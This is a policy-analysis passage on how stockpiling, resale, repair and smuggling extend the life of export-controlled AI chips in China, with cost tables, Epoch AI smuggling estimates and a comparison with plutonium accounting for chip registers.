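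Buying early can make sense even if a ban is unlikely. Suppose a company will need a chip in a year that costs $10,000 today. Computing power per dollar has recently risen 49% a year, so the same power should cost about $6,700 by then if the company can still buy legally. If a ban comes first, the company will have to pay a smuggler $25,000. Buying now costs $3,300 more if there is no ban and saves $15,000 if there is one, so it is cheaper on average when the chance of a ban is above 18%. The company can also use the chip in the meantime.

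### Chips bought before October 2023

By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Financial Times figures cited by Data Center Dynamics. They expected to receive about $1 billion of these in 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and the rest in 2024.

The United States published its new rules in mid-October with 30 days' notice, and Nvidia tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders within that period. But on 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the rules applied immediately (Fortune, 2023). Chinese buyers stood to lose more than $5 billion of chips they had ordered for 2024, so they secured only part of the reserve they had planned. Because ordered chips add to a stockpile only once they are delivered, dropping the notice period was probably the easiest way to limit it.

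Chips that had already arrived lasted a long time. In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan model "for at least a couple more generations", according to the South China Morning Post. In May 2025 he still promised enough chips for "a few more generations", KrASIA reports. By November 2026, after the United States had restricted the use of overseas data centres, he admitted that Tencent's next model would take longer to train, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Lau had good reason to reassure investors in the earlier statements, and Tencent had bought other chips by 2025, so it did not rely on the H800s alone for those three years.

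### DeepSeek's H800s

DeepSeek made the best-known use of chips bought before a ban cut off their supply. It released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the ban on H800 sales, and said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The final run used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have taken about 57 days on that many chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were less than 2% of the H800s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had bought.

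A stock of this size would worry anyone enforcing a limit on training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 40% of peak speed, 2,048 H800s would pass that limit in two weeks. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

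DeepSeek seems to have moved to newer chips for V4, which it released in April 2026. The evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026. Developers start training by filling a model with random numbers. The pattern depends on the chip that generates them, and traces of it survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched for the chip and settings that reproduce those traces. It matched V3 to the Hopper generation, which fits the H800s, and V4 to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, which needs an American licence for export to China. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

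The match identifies the chip that started the model, which may not be the chip that trained it. It also can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Huawei says its chips did part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Both can be true, since a developer can start a model on one kind of chip and continue on another.

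Other Chinese developers kept older chips in use for longer. Moonshot disclosed using H800s for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, 27 months after the ban. The newest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun that Unemployment Labs could read also match Hopper chips. Some of these companies may have used H100s or H200s, which leave the same traces, and may have rented them abroad. The evidence is therefore consistent with a three-year-old stockpile still training competitive models, but doesn't prove it.

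DeepSeek's attempts to replace Nvidia show why the stock was so valuable. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It then went back to Nvidia, according to a 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei.

Software has since made both Ascend chips and older Nvidia ones more useful. Chips that share a large model spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method that splits the work into small waves, so a chip can compute one wave while receiving data for the next. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it ran trained models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. The method should help most when the links between chips are slow, which was the H800's main handicap.

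DeepSeek now plans to rely on Huawei. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that V5 will use the Ascend 950 as its main training hardware. If the plan works, the H800s will have covered part of the wait for a domestic supplier, and Blackwell chips apparently the rest.

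### The H20 rush of early 2025

Chinese companies prepared more thoroughly for the next cut-off. They placed at least $16 billion of orders for H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about one million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. These rush orders were worth more than $12 billion, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. An executive at a large Chinese technology company said the industry had widely expected the curb.

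On 9 April the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in that quarter before the rule, and another $2.5 billion of H20s that it could not ship. At $12,000 a chip, the price implied by the rush orders, $4.6 billion would buy about 380,000 H20s, or four to five months' supply, compared with the year's supply that the companies had asked for.

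They wanted the H20s mainly to run finished models. Demand had jumped after DeepSeek's success, and in February Tencent had begun building DeepSeek's models into its messaging app, WeChat. The H20 suits this work because it has a lot of memory relative to its modest speed.

It is hard to say how long this reserve would have lasted by itself, because the United States said within months that it would license H20 sales again. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described a survey of 60 Chinese executives that forecast a shrinking market share for Nvidia as H20s became harder to find and Chinese chips replaced them. By then the Chinese government was also urging companies not to use H20s.

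Beijing has its own reasons to dislike stockpiling, since a large reserve of American chips would leave less demand for Huawei's. RTÉ reports that in January 2026 Beijing asked some companies to halt orders for the more powerful H200, partly to stop them rushing to stockpile it before the government had decided whether to allow the chip.

### Huawei's dies and memory

A company can also stockpile parts. An AI chip consists of one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. A packaging plant joins the dies and memory. Huawei stockpiled both parts.

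TSMC made the dies, although American rules already barred it from making them for Huawei. Huawei evaded those rules by ordering through a shell company in 2024, whereas the H800 and H20 buyers were legally buying before a new rule took effect. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million.

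Most of the memory came from Samsung. Chinese companies began buying it in early 2024 and accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. On 2 December the United States announced its first country-wide controls on HBM sales to China, giving suppliers until 31 December to comply. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the controls as aimed at chip designers such as Huawei.

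Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, out of 11.4 million that Patel and colleagues trace directly to Samsung. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million at more than $1 billion. Other suppliers brought China's total to about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which need eight each.

Huawei turned these reserves into Ascend chips. When the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs in 2025, it found TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that at least 1,000 of the finished chips later did some of the final training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

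Epoch AI estimates how quickly Huawei used the memory, assuming that it got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. The chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of them, including those ruined in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would have been enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026, and smuggled memory may have added another 150,000. The reserve would then have lasted about two years from the December 2024 rule. TrendForce, citing CSIS, reports that Huawei itself estimated half that.

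In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that running out of foreign memory would cut Huawei's 2026 output to well under a million chips. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, almost double the 800,000 in 2025. The difference comes largely from 750,000 chips that use a slower type of memory, which Chinese factories can already make in quantity. These chips suit only some kinds of work. Running out of a stockpiled part can therefore do less damage than expected if the holder has had two years to design around it.

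### What buying early costs

If the computing power that a dollar buys rises by *r* each year, buying compute *k* years early costs (1 + *r*)<sup>*k*</sup> times as much as waiting to buy the same amount. The table compares a rate of 35% with the 49% that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

| Years held before use | Cost relative to waiting, at 35% | At 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 times | 1.5 times |
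| 2 | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 4.5 times | 7.3 times |

Stockpiling uranium carries no such penalty. A country that enriches it three years early has to guard it and tie up money in it, but loses nothing else. Nuclear powers can afford to hold decades of supply, while a company that bought five years' worth of chips in advance would pay several times too much for most of them.

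However, the penalty applies only to chips that sit idle. Chinese companies use theirs, and an owner who uses a chip from the first day gets most of its value regardless of later prices.

In 2026 the penalty for buying early reversed for some chips. When B200s were selling for 158% of their original price, buyers who had paid the original price had spent 37% less than new buyers. Memory prices also rose. AI Frontiers estimates that the cost of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone, so the HBM stacks that Huawei bought in 2024 were probably worth more a year later. But these gains depend on a shortage. A company that bought H100s at the 2023 peak still lost heavily by buying early, and the usual penalty should return if supply catches up.

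### Machines that keep making chips

A holder can also stockpile the machines that make chips. The three kinds of reserve age differently.

| Reserve | What it needs before it can compute | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Electricity and a data centre | Nearly all still work after five years, but newer chips do the same work for less |
| Dies and memory | Each other, and a packaging plant | They should keep for years in storage, but fit only certain designs |
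| Chipmaking machines | Materials, skilled staff, spare parts and servicing | They can run for decades, but can't easily make denser chips |

Stockpiled parts can be incompatible with newer chips. Most of Huawei's Samsung memory stacks hold 16 gigabytes, but the Ascend 950DT, its newest chip for work that needs fast memory, takes stacks of at least 24. Huawei could therefore use what was left of its stockpile only in the older 910C.

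Chipmaking machines matter more than stockpiled chips because they produce new chips every month. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to them. At 20 million a year, it would match the TSMC reserve in less than two months. Limited memory supply and demand from other customers keep actual output far lower, but the machines would still be available after the TSMC dies ran out.

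China has bought many chipmaking tools. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost none two years earlier. CXMT, the country's main memory maker, expected the United States to blacklist it and stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. The United States had not blacklisted it by September 2025, so CXMT could keep buying.

The most important purchases are ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. The Dutch government published licensing rules for ASML's better machines in June 2023, and they took effect that September. ASML has never sold China its extreme ultraviolet machines. But its older NXT:1980 can make 7-nanometre-class chips if a factory exposes each layer several times, and in 2025 ASML could still sell it to some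 SMIC plants, according to Patel and colleagues.

Long-lasting chipmaking equipment brings back much of the problem that chip ageing was supposed to solve. A lithography machine from 2024 could still be printing chips in the 2040s, and refusing to sell a country new chips has little effect on a factory that is already running. This gives governments more reason to treat equipment sales strictly, as MIRI's draft does.

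A fixed set of machines keeps producing, but its chips also fall further behind each year. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 to 7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC's best process fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei will stay three to four years behind Nvidia until 2030. If the rest of the world's output grew 2.5-fold each year, a factory with steady output would lose about 94% of its share of new compute in three years.

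Foreign suppliers also keep some control over machines they have already sold. Lithography tools need regular maintenance, software and replacement parts, most of which come from the original maker. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and American equipment companies withdrew engineers. A government could shorten the machines' useful lives by cutting off all servicing, but it couldn't do the same to plutonium or, to any great extent, to installed chips.

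That hold has gaps and may weaken. Patel and colleagues note that suppliers of components in countries without matching controls, such as the Swiss valve maker VAT Group, can still ship to China. Huawei has also set up an equipment company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools, and has bought more than $9 billion of machines, partly to take them apart and learn from them. Export controls restrict packaging less, because American rules don't cover many of the tools for stacking dies. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines for bonding individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

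### A reserve is used up only once

Defenders of the controls can reply that a stockpile gives one dose of compute to a buyer whose needs keep growing. Suppose a country holds a reserve equal to *N* years of purchases at the current rate, and the amount of compute it wants to add grows by a factor *G* each year. The reserve lasts

time = ln(1 + *N* ln *G*) / ln *G* years

| Reserve, in years of current purchases | Needs stay the same | Needs grow 1.5 times a year | Needs grow 2.5 times a year |
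|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 4.0 years | 2.5 years |

When needs grow 2.5-fold each year, a reserve ten times as large lasts less than four times as long, and the buyer pays the early-buying penalty on most of it. No company could sensibly stockpile enough chips to stay competitive for a decade.

Huawei's reserve looks small on this scale. Its 910C does about 80% as much arithmetic as an H100, so all 13 million stacks of memory would have made at most 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 1.3 million every three weeks. Even with the reserve, Huawei's 2026 production comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's.

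The reply is weaker against a buyer that needs time more than quantity. Stockpiled TSMC dies kept Huawei in production through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC learned to make dies itself, and Patel and colleagues expected dies to stop limiting Huawei by the end of 2025. China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has not caught up as quickly, so the stockpile only delayed that shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. With no other source of HBM, Huawei's output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

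A stockpile also lasts longer if companies can refill it. Each American ban since 2022 has sent Chinese companies to another source, most recently to chips rented abroad, and each source supplied them for part of the time until the next became available. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If the United States keeps the remaining routes closed, China will have to make those chips mostly with chipmaking machines it already owns.

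## How do resale and repair extend the life of controlled chips?

A stockpile helps only its owner, but a resold chip can train or run models for someone its maker has never dealt with. Repair can return a broken chip to use. Both resale and repair weaken a control that applies mainly to the first sale.

### Where a chip goes after its first job

Most chips are probably first reused by their original owner. A company that bought H100s to train its largest models can move them to running finished models when its B200s arrive. When the owner sells, the buyer is often a smaller cloud company or a start-up, and may be in another country. A refurbisher may test the chips and replace faulty parts before the sale. In the end someone strips the chips for parts or scraps them.

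According to Hashrate Index, an industry blog, most used data-centre chips come from the largest cloud companies, which sell them directly or through firms that dispose of old business equipment. Companies that close AI projects and Bitcoin miners who had tried renting out GPUs also sell some. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so the size of the used market depends heavily on when those five sell.

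There is no public count of used chip sales. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) estimates that upgrades in 2025 and 2026 would put $4.2 billion of chips on the used market. It also reports that A100s that cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 were selling for $2,800 to $4,500, or about 30% of that price. At that ratio, the $4.2 billion of used chips would have cost roughly $14 billion new. The company is a reseller with an interest in a large market, so its figures are only a rough guide.

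Individual offers of used chips can be large. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, a marketplace for rented computing power, began handling used H100s and A100s. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. In October a dealer listed an entire decommissioned cluster on eBay for about $60 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The cluster's 9,600 A100s could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under ten days.

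### When the chips from the boom will be for sale

Nvidia's sales give a rough timetable. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's revenue from computing products in each financial year, which runs from February to January. Standard Mobile Company thinks big buyers now replace chips in under three years, though most of them spread the cost over about six.

| Bought in roughly | Nvidia's compute revenue | For sale if owners keep chips three years | If they keep them six years |
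|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.3 billion | 2025 | 2028 |
| 2023 | $38.9 billion | 2026 | 2029 |
| 2024 | $102.3 billion | 2027 | 2030 |
| February to October 2025 | $111.0 billion | 2028 | 2031 |

The largest wave of used chips would therefore reach the market between 2027 and 2031, though some chips will never be resold. The later dates seem more likely while computing power is scarce, because an owner who can rent out an old chip at a good price has little reason to sell it.

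### The argument that the used market is thin

Mihir Kshirsagar had argued that AI chips last only one to three years, and an Nvidia spokesperson had pointed out that other buyers reuse older chips. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough of these buyers, since Nvidia's data-centre sales had passed $115 billion a year and most businesses rent computing power instead of running their own chips.

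He also expects each new generation of chips to lower the price of the last. When Tesla cut the price of its new cars, used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year, and he thinks a faster Nvidia chip has a similar effect on older ones. The buyer of a used H100 also needs electricity, cooling, networking and people who can run it. The firms that have all these are mostly the ones already trying to rent out old chips, so buyers and sellers are largely the same companies.

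Evidence from 2026 goes against the claim about prices. Barkr, which tracks GPU resale, publishes a monthly index that compares each model only with itself, so a shift towards newer chips can't raise it. According to Barkr, the index rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. It relies partly on advertised prices, which sellers don't always get, but it would probably still have shown a collapse.

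Kshirsagar's evidence from rents is also weaker than he thinks. He cites December 2025 rents of $2.10 an hour for H100s and $1.35 for A100s, and concludes that owners were earning little more than their running costs. Those costs are only about $0.40 an hour. He reads the small gap between the two rents as a sign that both had collapsed, but customers were paying about twice as much per operation on an A100 as on an H100, which suggests the older chip was holding its value rather well.

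He expected H100s to become uneconomic "at any rental price" in data centres short of power once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were plentiful, because he considers Blackwell 25 times as efficient. According to Nvidia's specifications, Blackwell's peak speed per watt is about 1.8 times the H100's, so the 25-fold figure presumably applies to one kind of work that favours Blackwell. H100 rents rose in 2026 while Blackwell chips were spreading.

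Kshirsagar's point about power and cooling is stronger. The chips in the eBay cluster would draw 3.8 megawatts, and few buyers have that much power available. Vincent (2026), in *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, reports a warning from Linda Li of the recycling firm Re-Teck that owners who don't plan early for a second use of their hardware can be left with valuable equipment sitting idle. Chips were also in short supply in 2026. If all the chips bought in 2024 came up for sale at once, their dollar value would be more than twice that of the chips bought in 2023, and prices could still fall as Kshirsagar predicted.

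Resale prices for old chips could stay high in China even if they fell in America. By June 2026, five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. For a server with eight chips, that is about $10,250 a chip, compared with about $6,250 in the eBay listing, with the rest of the machine included in both prices. Export controls are meant to keep these chips out of China, but they have made old ones more valuable there than in America.

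### The repair trade in China

Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. It can't legally do so in China for the models the United States has banned there, so independent shops repair them. A Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), found about a dozen such shops, which mostly repair H100s and A100s.

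Buying, selling and repairing controlled AI chips is legal in China. One firm that had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years moved into AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was fixing up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) a chip. Another firm, which had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, could handle up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the chip's original price. Repairs range from replacing fans to diagnosing faulty memory and circuit boards.

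At those prices, repair is worthwhile. An H100 could earn its owner about $12,000 a year at early 2026 rents, enough to cover the repair in 6 to 12 weeks.

The trade gives less clear evidence of how long chips last. People in the industry told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and that failures were rising because some chips in China had been running around the clock for years. If that were typical, 20% to 50% of chips would need a repair each year, but staff replaced fewer than 1% of GPUs a year in the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer.

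The two figures measure different things, since a chip with a broken fan needs repair but not replacement. Repairers also see only the chips that break, and China's banned chips may have had rougher handling and poorer cooling than a university's. The number of repairs doesn't settle the question either. China had at least 285,000 advanced Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, counting only its H800s and the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in that year. The two firms can repair at most 700 chips a month between them, or about 3% of that total a year. A dozen firms repairing 500 a month each would cover 25%.

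Repair matters most if chips fail often. The table gives the share of a fixed stock still working after five years, for several failure rates and levels of repair.

| Chips that fail each year | No repairs | Half repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| 9% | 62% | 79% | 91% |
| 20% | 33% | 59% | 82% |

GPUs that are beyond repair can supply parts to fix others. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), based on visits to shops in China, describes technicians salvaging valuable components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. A country cut off from new chips can therefore lose working chips more slowly than the raw failure rate suggests, if it has skilled technicians and enough broken boards.

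### How many chips reach China illegally

Demand for repairs is a sign that many banned chips have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's compute. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips for sale inside it.

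The first calculation starts with indictments and press investigations that allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Because some allegations will be wrong and some of the chips may never have arrived, Epoch AI counts the uncertain cases only in part, then cuts the total by about another fifth. It also assumes that only about a quarter of diversion is discovered. If 190,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, cutting that by one-fifth leaves 152,000, and multiplying by four gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's own simulation, which varies all these assumptions, has a median of 530,000.

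For the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an estimate for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The first two figures are very uncertain, with estimates of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year.

| Calculation | Middle estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
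| Reported cases, scaled up | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the two is only moderately reassuring, because both draw on some of the same press investigations. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger, the Supermicro case, prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million of the roughly $2.5 billion in servers reached China, although other passages of the indictment suggest that at least half did.

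The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Like material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, the gap of about 50,000 does not prove theft. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

Online listings and customs records point the same way. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 offers of banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents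 at the Supermicro case's price per unit of computing power, though some of it may reflect how the two countries record goods in transit.

Direct documentary evidence covers far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips in about six months, and records of 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It says these counts almost certainly understate the problem because they include only chips that the documents name.

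Prosecutions have continued in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes court records that accuse three people of conspiring to smuggle chips and break export controls; the government had until June to decide on formal charges. Enforcement seems to have reduced supply for a time. In April, a crackdown on smuggling helped nearly double the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips in China, to about $1 million, according to The Standard. Higher prices give owners in China more reason to repair old chips and smugglers more reason to take risks.

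### Who keeps track of a used chip

American export rules depend on a chip's performance, not its age, so a six-year-old A100 needs a licence for China just as a new one does. The rules still apply when a foreign owner resells it abroad, but resales are hard to check. Nvidia knows its direct customers but may have no dealings with whoever buys from them, and a sale within the United States usually needs no licence. Each seller has to judge whether the buyer is likely to send the chips on, and the government has few officials to investigate afterwards. C4ADS wants officials to verify the end user after the sale as well.

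An ownership register would help governments keep track of resold chips. In Shavit's inspection scheme, the directory of chip owners stays useful only if someone updates it whenever a chip is sold or damaged. An inspector who checks a chip's serial number also confirms that the owner has not secretly sold it. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar register of owners and locations, which they think governments could set up in under a year. Ansari proposes a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accountancy.

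Resale makes a register of chips more expensive to check. Suppose 100,000 chips sit in one data centre and inspectors check 300 of them at random. If the owner sells the chips to 1,000 buyers who take 100 each, inspectors would have to visit about 260 sites to check 300 chips. Small operators also have less to lose than Microsoft or Amazon from failing to report a sale.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could also register data centres that draw more than about one megawatt, roughly 1,000 H100s. This threshold is stricter for old chips than for new ones, because one megawatt runs about 1,750 A100s, which do a little over half as much arithmetic as 1,000 H100s. But many buyers of used chips would still draw too little power to have to register.

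Some resold chips are new. In November 2026, days after the United States restricted overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for such data centres, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The president of the marketplace GPU Mart said the rule directly caused the surge. Some of the chips may go to buyers the United States approves of, but B300 servers were also on sale in Shenzhen, where a vendor said that Russians and Iranians bought Nvidia chips from him too. A rule that makes chips useless to their current owners puts them back on the market, so checks on resale matter most just after a new rule takes effect.

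### The contrast with plutonium and uranium

Plutonium and HEU have no open resale market. The material moves between governments or under government licence, and even in America's plan to transfer surplus plutonium to private companies, the government first chose five companies. In most countries the IAEA checks the accounts on both sides of a transfer. Privately offering plutonium for sale is a crime almost everywhere, so police can act on the offer itself. But an offer of a thousand used H100s is normally legitimate, so investigators have to work out which of many similar sales will send chips to a banned country.

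Detectors at borders and ports can also pick up the neutrons and gamma rays that plutonium emits, though the weaker radiation from HEU is harder to detect. The same detectors cannot distinguish a crate of H100s from other electronics.

But small undetected amounts matter much less for chips than for plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. If all 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found were H100s, they would take about seven months to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. A chip register could therefore still be useful if it missed a few thousand chips, whereas missing a few kilograms of plutonium would defeat the purpose of nuclear inspections.

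### More holders, but of a shrinking share

Resale mostly spreads chips that make up a shrinking share of the world's stock. If that stock keeps growing at its recent pace, all the chips sold by the end of 2024 will make up only about 5% of it by the end of 2027, so even reselling every one of them would move only a small part of the total.

Even a tenth of the chips sold by the end of 2024 would be about 670,000 H100-equivalents. If that many reached China, they would match Epoch AI's estimate of everything smugglers delivered through 2025. Barnett points out that most AI compute now sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track, but he expects chips to spread unless governments intervene. He thinks this would be harder to reverse than the hiding of chips in secret facilities, because governments with enough political will could still recover hidden chips. He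 also worries that distributed training could let developers combine many small clusters, each below the legal limit, to build a dangerous model.

Large training runs still work far better on chips in one place with fast links between them, so a thousand scattered owners of 100 A100s each cannot yet match one owner of 100,000. But small clusters can run finished models, so the chips' age does little to help a government worried about that use. That government still has some time to start registering chips. If owners keep their chips for at least three years, a register opened in early 2027 would be in place before most of the chips bought in 2024 and 2025 came up for sale.
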